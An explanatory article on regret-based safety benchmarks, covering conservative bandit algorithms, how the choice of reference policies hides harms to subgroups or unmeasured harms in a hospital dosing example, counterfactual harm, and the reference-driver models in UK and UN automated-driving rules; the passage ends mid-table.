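All of these algorithms can see how the other policies perform without following them. A real hospital can't, because it sees only the outcome of the dose it gave. Lattimore proved that with such limited feedback, if an algorithm chooses among K options over T rounds and its worst-case regret against one of them is B, then its worst-case regret against some other option is at least of order TK/B. If B is constant, that regret is linear in T.

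The system must try an option to learn about it. If a rival is worse than the baseline by ε per decision, each trial loses ε, and it takes about 1/ε² trials to distinguish that difference from noise, so the total loss is about 1/ε. A system that may lose only B to the baseline can lose about B/K on each of K rivals, so it can't test for differences smaller than about K/B. A rival that is better by K/B per decision can therefore go unnoticed for the whole run, and over T decisions the system loses TK/B by not following it.

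If the hospital treats its three policies as three options, the possible combinations for 10,000 doses are roughly these, ignoring constants.

| Worst-case regret against the clinician | Against each of the other two |
|---|---|
| 141 | 141 |
| 50 | 400 |
| 10 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |

Because of constant factors, Lattimore's lower bound is about 8 times weaker than these figures, and his matching algorithm is guaranteed only to within a factor of 252. The pattern is still clear, and he calls it "elegant, but disappointing". Under full feedback, lowering the bound against the clinician from 74 to 1 raised the bound against the others to several hundred. Under bandit feedback, the same change would leave the hospital with no useful guarantee against the others.

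### A baseline that already experiments

Lattimore's theorem concerns a baseline that always takes the same option. If the baseline instead chooses at random, the system can learn about every option while doing exactly what the baseline would do. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use this in *Best of Both Worlds*, assuming that the baseline gives every option a probability of at least δ. Under bandit feedback, their algorithm's expected regret is at most 1 against the baseline and of order √T/δ against the best option, up to logarithmic factors.

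The algorithm is Phased Aggression with losses estimated as in Exp3. These estimates can become very large when an option is very unlikely, and a few large estimates could end a phase by mistake. But while the baseline still has a substantial share of the decisions, no option's probability falls far below δ, so the estimates stay bounded.

Games motivated the work of Müller and colleagues. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability ⅓ breaks even on average against anyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. A standard learning algorithm would soon win nearly every round against that opponent, but over T rounds a clever opponent could make it lose an amount of order √T. With the random strategy as the baseline, their algorithm loses at most a constant amount in expectation and can still win an amount proportional to T against the player who always chooses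 rock.

The hospital could build such a baseline by choosing a policy at random for each patient, with a 90% chance of following the clinician and a 5% chance of following each of the others. On the earlier figures this baseline would lose 241.5, hardly more than the clinician's 240, but the hospital doesn't know those figures beforehand. If the software did the worst possible harm on every dose, the baseline would lose nearly 500 more than the clinician, and the system could lose as much and still meet its guarantee. The baseline now includes the loss from experimenting, so the method makes sense when people have already accepted that loss, for example in a randomised trial.

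If the baseline never uses some options, the algorithm can run on the rest. It keeps its constant regret against the baseline, but it competes only with the best option that the baseline uses. For example, it would never test a drug that the baseline never prescribes, however good the drug might be.

Müller and colleagues also proved that an algorithm with constant regret against such a baseline must have regret of at least order √(T/δ) against the best option. For 10,000 doses and a δ of 0.05, this lower bound is about 450, ignoring constants, while their algorithm's rate gives about 2,000. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) closed this gap up to logarithmic factors by using a different learner inside the phases.

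Hu and colleagues mainly study delay. If a dose takes weeks to show its effect, the record used to decide when a phase should end is out of date. The learner may seem ahead of the baseline only because the harm from its latest choices hasn't appeared yet. Prudent-Banker therefore requires a larger lead before it increases the learner's share, and the extra margin grows with the square root of the total delay D, the sum of all the waiting times. Since D isn't known in advance, the algorithm starts with an estimate and restarts with a higher one whenever the estimate proves too low. Its regret is of order log D against the baseline and √(T/δ) + √(D/δ) against the best option, up to logarithmic factors. Hu and colleagues prove that the delay term is unavoidable for an algorithm with this kind of guarantee. If each of 10,000 outcomes arrives 100 doses late, D is about a million and √(D/δ) is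 ten times √(T/δ).

In the simulations, which used 50,000 decisions and 100 options, the algorithm's loss stayed close to or below the baseline's, with and without delays. But the baseline gave about 90% of its probability to the option that was best in hindsight, so the simulations are a fair test of whether the algorithm stays near a good baseline but only weakly test whether it abandons a poor one.

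### Allowing a fixed fraction

A guarantee weaker than constant regret could be enough for many organisations. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. They require the total reward at every moment to stay above a fraction 1 − α of what the existing version would have earned by then. This permits a shortfall that grows in proportion to T, so it avoids Lattimore's trade-off.

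Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, tracks a budget, which is the reward earned so far minus the required minimum. Suppose the existing site earns 0.5 per visit and α is 0.1, so the minimum is 0.45 per visit. Each visit to the existing site adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested version might earn nothing and reduce the budget by 0.45, so the company can first try one after nine visits to the existing site. From then on, the algorithm picks the version with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, then uses pessimistic estimates to check that showing it would not make the budget fall below zero. If it could, the visitor gets the existing site. As evidence for a good new version grows, its pessimistic estimate rises and the algorithm can use it more often.

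The simpler plan is to run only the existing site until the budget can cover any later loss. Wu and colleagues show that this plan multiplies the regret against the best version by a factor that grows as α shrinks, while Conservative UCB only adds a term to it. They also prove that some added term is unavoidable, even if the company has to meet its minimum only at the end.

Later papers modified the constraint. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the baseline can choose a different action in each situation, as a clinician does. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the system receives, whereas Wu and colleagues' main algorithm applies it to expected rewards.

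A fraction that is reasonable for revenue can allow far too much harm. If the reward for a dose is 1 minus its loss, the clinician earns 9,760 over 10,000 doses, for a total loss of 240. An α of 10% would let the system earn as little as 8,784, for a total loss of 1,216, about five times the clinician's. To allow only 10% more harm than the clinician does, the hospital would have to set α to about 0.25%.

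### Checking a new policy before using it

The hospital could also avoid experiments on patients altogether and use its existing records to decide whether a new policy is good enough. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, build a model from data of how actions lead to consequences, together with a limit on how wrong the model might be in each situation. Every model within those limits counts as plausible. They then look for the policy π whose smallest advantage over the baseline, across all plausible models ξ, is as large as possible:

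$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi}\;\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\text{baseline},\xi)\bigr)$$

Here ρ is the total reward that a policy would earn under a given model, with later rewards usually counting for less. The baseline's advantage over itself is 0, so the resulting policy can't be worse than the baseline under any plausible model. The models include the consequences of each action, so the comparison also covers what would have happened if the hospital had followed the baseline from the start. Hedge's table of fixed losses doesn't include this.

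The usual test is stricter because it accepts a new policy only if its reward under the worst plausible model is at least the baseline's reward under the best one. In the paper's example of the difference, there are two plausible models, and the new policy can take either of two actions or toss a coin between them.

| Policy | Reward under model 1 | Reward under model 2 | Smallest advantage over the baseline |
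|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Action B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The coin toss beats the baseline by 0.5 whichever model is true, but it fails the usual test because 1.5 is less than 2. Even the baseline fails this test when compared with itself. Petrik and colleagues compare both policies under the same model, which avoids rejecting a policy over uncertainty that affects both equally.

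Their method can also combine the old policy with the new one, whereas earlier methods used one or the other everywhere. The hospital could change the doses for common kinds of patient, on whom it has plenty of data, and keep the clinician's doses for rare ones. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues therefore suggest an approximation that treats the baseline's consequences as known exactly. This is often reasonable, since the records usually come from running the baseline, and in their experiments the approximation did considerably better than the usual approach when the model was uncertain. The guarantee still depends on the limits placed on the model's errors. If patients respond in a way that none of the plausible models includes, the new policy can be worse than the old one.

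## How does the choice of panel hide or expose risk?

The same system can pass or fail a regret test depending on which policies are on the panel. In the hospital, the assistant loses 260 over 10,000 doses. The table shows its regret as policies are added to the panel, the last of which is a new policy that loses only 120.

| Panel | Lowest total loss | Assistant's regret | Tolerance of 50 | Tolerance of 100 |
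|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 310 | −50 | Pass | Pass |
| Software and clinician | 240 | 20 | Pass | Pass |
| Software, clinician and protocol | 200 | 60 | Fail | Pass |
| All three and the new policy | 120 | 140 | Fail | Fail |

The assistant gives the same doses to the same patients in every row. Regret depends only on the panel's best member, so a developer could add fifty poor programs without making the test harder, or make the test much easier by leaving out the protocol. The size of a panel is therefore a poor guide to how strict it is. Regulators face the same problem when they choose the model of a careful driver that an automated car must match.

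### Mistakes that every reference makes

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients have a gene variant that makes the usual dose too strong. All three reference policies give these patients the usual dose, at a loss of 0.8 each, which accounts for 80 of the protocol's total loss of 200. If the assistant makes the same mistake, its regret on these patients is zero even though it causes 80 units of avoidable harm. The new policy in the table, which loses 120, could be the protocol plus a test for the variant.

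The definition allows the assistant to avoid a shared mistake but doesn't require it to. An assistant that found the right dose for these patients would lose 180, for a regret of −20 against the original panel. But it might have trouble finding that dose. Exp4, for example, only draws doses that at least one policy recommends, so if none of them recommends a lower dose, the hospital never learns that one would work better.

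*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) uses a definition of fairness with the same limitation. A rule is unfair to a group only if another rule in a given family does significantly better on that group, so a rule can count as fair however badly the group fares. The paper's method can accept new rules while it runs, so the hospital could add the gene test once somebody discovers the problem. However, the guarantee relative to the new rule would cover only later patients.

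Several references help only if they make different mistakes. If each of the three had an independent 50% chance of missing the variant, they would all miss it one time in eight. But if the clinician learned dosing from the protocol and programmers copied the protocol into the software, the chance of all three missing it would be close to 50%.

### Harm concentrated in one group

A total can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 500 of the patients are children, and the losses divide like this.

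| Policy | 9,500 adults | 500 children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 232 | 8 | 240 |
| Protocol | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Older software | 280 | 30 | 310 |
| AI assistant | 150 | 110 | 260 |

The assistant's overall regret is still 60, which is within a tolerance of 100. The assistant does better than any reference policy on adults, but it does nearly 14 times as much harm to children as the clinician.

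Regret per group makes this visible. It is the system's loss on a group minus the lowest loss any reference policy has on that group. Here it is −30 for adults and 102 for children. This standard is also stricter overall, because the best references for the two groups lose 188 in total, compared with 200 for the best single policy.

Blum and Lykouris show that an algorithm can keep regret low for every group and for the whole population at once. They use "sleeping experts", which are policies that give advice on some decisions and abstain on others:

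1. Make a copy of every reference for each group, and let it give advice only on members of that group. Keep one more copy of each that gives advice on everyone.
2. For each patient, pick at random among the copies that are giving advice, favouring those that have done better than the system so far.
3. Observe the losses and update the records of those copies.

AdaNormalHedge, mentioned earlier for its guarantee on large panels, can do this. Its regret on a group of n patients is of order √(n ln N), where N is the number of copies. Three references and two groups give nine copies, so the bound is about 33 for the children and 148 for all patients, ignoring constants. A bound of 33 would rule out the assistant's regret of 102. However, the guarantee per person is weaker in small groups. It is 0.015 per patient overall and 0.07 per child, and would be about 0.35 per patient for a further group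 of 20 with a rare disease.

The groups may overlap, as long as a patient's loss counts equally in each. Otherwise the goal can be impossible, as Blum and Lykouris prove for a score that averages the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate. For example, suppose a system predicts who will react badly to a drug. Twenty patients belong to both group A and group B. Ten of them will react, but nothing distinguishes them from the ten who won't. Group A also has 90 patients who will obviously react, and group B also has 90 who obviously won't.

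If the system predicts "no reaction" for the twenty, group A's average error rate is 5% and group B's is 50%, because the system misses everyone in group B who reacts. Predicting "reaction" reverses the figures. With a separate rule for each group, both could get 5%, but any single rule, even a random one, leaves at least one group at 27.5% or more.

The guarantees are also weaker if the hospital learns the outcome only for patients who get the drug. Blum and Lykouris give three methods for this case, and the best bound for the 500 children is about 150, ignoring constants. They also show that with standard sleeping-experts algorithms, a group can sometimes do better by withholding one of its own rules. People who nominate references may therefore have a reason to leave out a good one.

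### Harms that the loss leaves out

Suppose the loss records only whether a patient's symptoms persist, not the kidney damage that some doses cause months later. Someone then adds a high-dose program to the panel.

| Policy | Recorded loss | Kidney damage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Protocol | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| High-dose program | 90 | 400 | 490 |

The high-dose program has the best score and does the most harm. With a tolerance of 100, the hospital would reject an exact copy of its clinician, whose regret is now 150, and accept an exact copy of the high-dose program. A good learning algorithm makes this worse because it moves towards the high-dose program faster.

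The hospital could record kidney damage as a second loss, but it would then need a definition of regret that covers both losses. Xu and Klabjan (2023), in *Pareto Regret Analyses in Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandit*, study one that doesn't require weighting the losses against each other. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Pareto regret is roughly the smallest improvement, applied equally to every measure, after which no Pareto-optimal option would clearly beat the system.

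Xu and Klabjan prove that Pareto regret never exceeds ordinary regret on any single measure. A system that matched the high-dose program on symptoms would therefore have no Pareto regret, even if it ruined every patient's kidneys. Xu and Klabjan's algorithms use this result by choosing one measure and running an ordinary bandit algorithm on it. This efficiently keeps Pareto regret low, but Pareto regret is unsuitable as a safety standard because it can be low even when a system does serious harm on other measures.

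Requiring low regret on each loss separately would be safer, but it may be impossible. The lowest symptom loss in the table is 90 and the lowest kidney loss is 50, and no policy comes close to both. The hospital could instead require the system to do almost as well as the protocol on both losses. A system can always meet that requirement by following the protocol.

### The best policy for each situation

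Ordinary regret compares the system with the single reference that does best over the whole run. A stricter benchmark would use whichever reference is best in each situation, as regret per group does for adults and children. Choosing references this way is harder when one decision affects the next, because policies that work well separately can work badly when combined.

Suppose a patient needs 10 mg of a drug every day. The clinician gives it in the morning and the protocol gives it in the evening, and both work well. If the system tosses a coin each morning and each evening to decide which to follow, the patient gets 10 mg on half the days, 20 mg on a quarter and nothing on the rest. Hedge also picks a policy afresh for each decision, so to avoid this the hospital would have to treat a whole day's treatment as one decision.

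*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) warns that a fixed mixture can be quite bad even if only one of its policies is bad. It also rejects multiplying the policies' probabilities for each action, because this fails when the policies aren't random. In the morning, the clinician never withholds the drug and the protocol never gives it, so the product is zero for both actions.

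Cheng and colleagues describe two better methods. Both use the value Vₖ(s), the total reward that reference k would earn on average if it took over in state s and chose every action from then on. The state has to include any earlier event that still matters, such as the morning dose.

- **Max-following** does what the reference with the highest value in the current state would do.
- **Max-aggregation** looks one step ahead and takes the action a that maximises

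$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_k V_k(s')\Bigr]$$

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. In the example, the protocol has a low value after a morning dose because it would give another 10 mg in the evening. Max-following therefore stays with the clinician.

If the values are exact, each method does at least as well as every reference from every state. Max-following switches to another reference only when that reference has at least as high a value, so a switch never lowers the expected total. Neither method is always better than the other. If one reference is best everywhere, max-following copies it, while max-aggregation may improve on it.

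Combining reference policies can earn much more than following any one of them. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, two policies earn ½ each, switching between them once earns ¾, and switching twice earns 1. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) describes two policies that each earn at most 2 in total, however long the run lasts, while max-following earns 1 at every step.

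In practice the values are estimates, but Hussing and colleagues prove that small errors lower the system's total only slightly relative to the best single reference. If at each of H steps the system follows a reference whose value is within about ε/H of the highest, its total is lower than the best single reference's by at most an amount of order ε. They tested a simplified version of their algorithm on simulated robot arms, combining two older policies for each new task. The combined policy always did at least as well as the better of the two, and it sometimes completed tasks that neither could.

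The extra gain from combining policies is much more fragile. In one example, exact max-following earns about H − 2, but an error of ε in the estimated values at the start can reduce this to 0. In another, three references are tied at the start, and max-following earns either H − 2 or 0 depending on how it breaks the tie. Max-following is a sensible way to build a system but a poor benchmark for a safety test, because a tiny error could completely change the required score.

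### Benchmarks that penalise variation

Investors often prefer a score that penalises variation, such as the average reward minus the standard deviation. A hospital might also prefer steady results to results that are usually excellent but occasionally disastrous.

Regret doesn't work well with such scores. Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman prove in *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning* that no learning algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret on this one, even with full feedback and only two references. They call the result "constant regret" because they measure the shortfall per decision, but the total grows linearly.

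The proof uses two investments. The volatile one pays 0 or 2 at random each day for n days, and then pays 1 every day after that. The steady one always pays 0.25. These payoffs are typical scores.

| Strategy | Score after n days | Score after 2n days |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile investment | 0 | 0.29 |
| Steady investment | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Steady for n days, then volatile | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An investor who starts with the steady investment has the best score after n days. If she then changes to the volatile one, she earns 1 a day from then on, but the jump from 0.25 to 1 counts as variation and her final score is only 0.25. She could put a little money into the volatile investment from the start, which would raise her final score but lower her score after n days. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that no strategy can make the shortfalls at both times vanish. Under ordinary regret, a system that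 changes to a better policy does as well as that policy from then on, but when variation counts, its earlier results keep lowering its score.

*Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning* (Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao, 2018) shows that worst-case regret is still linear when the variance replaces the standard deviation, even if the rewards are random and no adversary is involved. Two options may have almost the same score because one has both a higher average reward and a higher variance. The learner can't tell for a long time which is better, so its choice depends on chance, which adds variance. If it picks options with average rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 equally often, the extra variance is 0.09 per decision. For a fixed gap between the scores, however, regret under bandit feedback can grow as slowly as ln T.

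Even-Dar and colleagues achieve a limited version of the goal. Their algorithm's average shortfall tends to zero if the score penalises only departures from the recent average, taken over a window much shorter than √T. For T = 10,000 doses, that window is well under 100 doses.

Another measure of risk is the average of the worst losses, for example the worst 5%. This isn't a sum over decisions either, so ordinary regret doesn't apply to it directly. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) sets a fixed limit on this average and turns staying below the limit into a regret problem. The limit is absolute, so whether behaviour is acceptable no longer depends on a panel.

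The hospital could more simply make severe harms count for more in the loss itself. If a death counts as 1 and a bout of nausea as 0.001, one death weighs as much as 1,000 bouts of nausea. The total is still a sum over decisions, so the usual regret bounds apply.

### Harm to individual patients

Regret also lets a benefit to one patient cancel out harm to another. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Drug A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Drug B cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Because 80% of patients survive with either drug, the drugs have the same regret against any reference. But drug A kills no one, while half of the patients drug B kills would have lived without treatment.

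Counterfactual harm compares each person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action:

$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{0,\; U(\text{default}) - U(\text{action})\}\bigr]$$

Here U is how good the outcome is for that person. Benefit is the same formula with the two terms swapped. If survival counts as 1 and the default is no treatment, drug A has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, while drug B has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the average improvement over the default, which is 0.3 for both drugs. Regret against the default measures only this difference.

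One proposal is to subtract an extra penalty for harm from the score. In a model based on clinical trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one avoided 90% of the expected harm and lost only 2% of the effect.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. In its example, four patients each choose between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm rate to ¼.

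Another test of the method used simulated records of 8,916 HIV patients, with one of four treatments as the default. The penalties of 3 and 7 set how heavily the method weighs harm.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Learned without a penalty for harm | 6.06 | 27% |
| Learned with a penalty of 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| Learned with a penalty of 7 | 5.10 | 7% |

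These harm rates depend partly on an assumption about how strongly a patient's outcomes under different treatments are correlated, because nobody can observe the same patient under two treatments. A trial of either drug A or drug B would find that 50% survive without treatment and 80% with it, which is consistent with any harm rate from 0 to 20%. Other assumptions hardly changed Li and colleagues' results, and with a penalty of 7 the harm rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.7%.

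Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, limit the harm in the worst case that fits the data, so they don't have to assume a particular correlation. Their method ranks groups of patients by how much they would gain from a change of treatment per unit of possible harm, then changes their treatment in that order until it reaches the limit. They discuss a much-debated example in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It harms no women, but it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. They argue that women should get the treatment first if there isn't enough for everyone.

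All of these methods need a default, because "harm is inherently relative", as Scauda and colleagues put it. Choosing the default raises the same question as choosing a panel. Withholding treatment harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but it harms 30% of patients if the default is drug A. In the HIV data, the recorded treatment has a harm rate of 38%, but its rate would be zero by definition if it were the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which judges harm against a default level of wellbeing, accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the default, for example in cases of euthanasia.

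A default that changes over time can also end up back at the option it started from. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis in *Counterfactual Harm*, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
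| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that approved each change because it helped at least as many patients as it harmed would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if it had done nothing.

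Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which can't produce such a circle. The average rank here is 3.5 for all three options. The formula used by Richens and colleagues accounts for the size of each harm, so if the ranks serve as U, benefit equals harm in every comparison. Any extra penalty for harm then makes the default option win, whichever option that is. Such a penalty can protect patients from reckless changes, but it also favours existing practice even when the alternatives are just as good.

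### Broad panels and narrow panels

Every policy added to a panel is another chance to expose avoidable harm. Anyone who wants an easy test has to keep every good policy off the panel, which is harder when many people can nominate one. If each policy had an independent 50% chance of catching a problem like the gene variant, ten policies would all miss it only about one time in 1,000. Because this depends on independence, a policy from a hospital with different training and patients helps more than several variants of the protocol. A larger panel also adds little regret under full feedback.

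Any system that copies the panel's best-scoring member passes a regret test, so every member has to be safe enough to copy. This favours a narrow panel. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of scoring very well by causing a harm that the loss leaves out. A panel of three would have about a 3% chance of containing at least one such policy, and a panel of 300 about a 95% chance. The hospital can examine three policies closely but probably not 300, some of which may be out of date or even malicious. Under bandit feedback, it would also have to try out many of the 300 on patients.

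Which argument is stronger depends mostly on how many of the harms that matter are included in the loss. If nearly all of them are, extra references do little damage and the hospital should welcome them. If the loss leaves out serious harms, the hospital should limit the panel to policies it would trust to run unsupervised.

The two kinds of panel could also serve different purposes. The system would learn only from a few policies that people have examined, while auditors would compare its results with those of many more policies, group by group. If one of the other policies scored much better than the system, someone would have to find out whether it used a better dose or caused a harm that nobody had measured.

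## How do driving rules use human and rule-based models as a safety standard?

Rules for automated driving require a car to be at least as safe as a good human driver, so they already define acceptable behaviour by comparison with a reference policy. For one type of motorway system, the reference driver is defined precisely enough that engineers can simulate whether it would have avoided a particular crash.

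### The careful and competent driver

Section 2 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare principles for assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

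The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains a draft of the principles. The draft sets the minimum at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher standard. This is still stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk, distracted and tired drivers. The draft describes good driving through ten principles, such as responding to hazards early and behaving predictably. The Dutch vehicle authority defines the standard more concretely, as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

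The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. The UK government planned to have the secondary legislation for automated vehicles in place by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

The United Nations is introducing a similar standard. A UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to the new UN regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

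The new regulation covers far more situations than any single driver model could. In *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a UK proposal would let manufacturers use either a reference driver or a list of behaviours, provided they explain how they apply the standard. Under another draft amendment on the site, no approach is presumed better than the others. Manufacturers would therefore help choose their own reference, and that choice can decide whether a system passes. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

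### The driver models in Regulation 157

An older rule, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), is much more specific. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation separates preventable from unpreventable crashes by simulating a competent and careful human driver. The version approved in 2021 called this driver "skilled and attentive", as quoted in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024).

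The simulations cover three scenarios: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. The regulation offers two driver models as guidance, and neither can steer. For a cut-in, they work as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to react when | the other car's centre is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | the other car's movement suggests a possible collision |
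| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to assess the risk and 0.75 s to respond | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s | up to 4 m/s² for a moderate risk and 6 m/s² for an imminent one |

Model 1 brakes only if the cars would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds. Model 2 uses fuzzy logic to score danger from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion.

The binding part of the regulation also contains a formula for cut-ins. Once the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

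$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where v is the difference between the two cars' speeds in metres per second. The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s². Removing a speed difference of v takes v²/12 metres, and the cars would cover that distance in v/12 seconds without braking. The other 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before full braking. The requirement applies only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and the other car keeps a steady, lower speed.

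### A cut-in with numbers

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The lanes are 3.5 m wide and the cars are 2 m wide. The slower car starts from the centre of its lane and moves sideways towards the automated car's lane at 1 m/s. When it is 0.375 m off centre, it is 20 m ahead of the automated car. The gap is shrinking by 10 m every second.

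Model 1 does the following:

1. It waits 1.15 seconds, during which the gap shrinks from 20 m to 8.5 m.
2. It builds up to full braking over 0.6 seconds. The gap shrinks to 3.0 m and the speed difference falls to 7.7 m/s.
3. At full braking it needs another 3.9 m to remove the rest of the difference. It has only 3.0 m, so it hits the slower car at a relative speed of about 14 km/h.

By this model, the crash is unpreventable.

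Model 2 starts to react as soon as the slower car moves sideways, 0.375 seconds earlier than model 1, and its delay is shorter. It starts braking when the gap is still 16 m. Even at 4 m/s², it needs about 14 m to avoid the collision, so the same crash counts as preventable under this model.

The formula also requires the system to avoid this crash. The slower car's wheel is 0.3 m over the marking after about 0.7 seconds. The cars are then 1.3 seconds from a collision, which is more than the formula's limit of 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds. Since the formula is binding and the models are only guidance, a manufacturer couldn't rely on model 1 to excuse this crash.

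Model 2 can also be the stricter test. If the slower car moved sideways at only 0.5 m/s, the gap would shrink to 6.5 m by the time its wheel was 0.3 m over the marking, and the formula would no longer require the system to avoid a crash. Model 2 would still avoid the crash because it reacts to the sideways movement long before the wheel crosses the marking.

### Comparing the models with each other and with people

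In 2022 researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared four models of this kind. Two were already in the regulation, and both either did nothing or braked fully. The third was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules proposed by industry rather than a model of a person. It calculates the distance a car needs to avoid a collision and requires a response when the actual distance is shorter. The fourth was the researchers' own fuzzy-logic model, which is now model 2 in the regulation.

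In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) ran the regulation's models on ordinary motorway traffic filmed by drones. The fuzzy model often braked for cars in the next lane that never crossed the lane marking. Ordinary traffic is good for finding such unnecessary braking, but it contains few of the emergencies that the regulation uses the models to judge.

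Olleja and colleagues therefore tested the regulation's current models on 38 real near-crashes in the United States, all caused by cars cutting in. They removed the human driver's braking from each recording and kept the car at a constant speed until the model braked. The other car followed its recorded path. If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
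|---|---|---|
| Typical start of braking, compared with the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Model 1 crashed in three situations that real drivers had survived. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, but the model used the same delay as for a slow lane change. Model 2 braked too readily. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

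The human drivers have a perfect record partly because the researchers left out crashes. This probably matters little, because only 3 of the 685 events originally selected were crashes. The drivers were also mostly young, and there is no reason to think they were unusually careful. A model of a careful driver should brake at least as early as these drivers did, so the results are strong evidence that model 1 is too lenient for fast cut-ins.

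It is harder to say whether model 2 is too strict. Because it brakes early, a crash could be classified as preventable even when a careful person could not have avoided it. A manufacturer might object, but the extra caution could also save lives. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing reference drivers on both near-crashes and crashes, and comparing when they brake as well as whether they crash.

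### Crashes that the reference excuses

If the loss is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the system's regret can't be more than 0 in a scenario where the reference driver crashes. A crash by the system therefore counts as acceptable in that scenario, even if an automated car could easily have avoided it.

In the cut-in above, an automated car that braked as hard as model 1, but started 0.3 seconds after the slower car was 0.375 m off centre, would avoid the collision by about 7.5 m. If it waited as long as model 1 does, it would crash, and the crash would be excused under model 1. Crashes that a driver could have avoided only by steering are also excused under both driver models.

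Regulation 157 acknowledges that an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that a human driver could not. It also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. This requirement is absolute, but the driver models can't test it because they show only what a person could have done. Testing it would need a separate model of what the automated car could have done with its own sensors and brakes.

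### Passing every scenario and crashing less often

A system that matches a reference driver in every scenario can still crash more often than one that doesn't. Suppose the reference driver avoids a crash in 900 of 1,000 dangerous cut-ins.

| | Crashes in the 900 that the reference avoids | Crashes in the other 100 | Total | Result scenario by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 100 | 100 | Pass |
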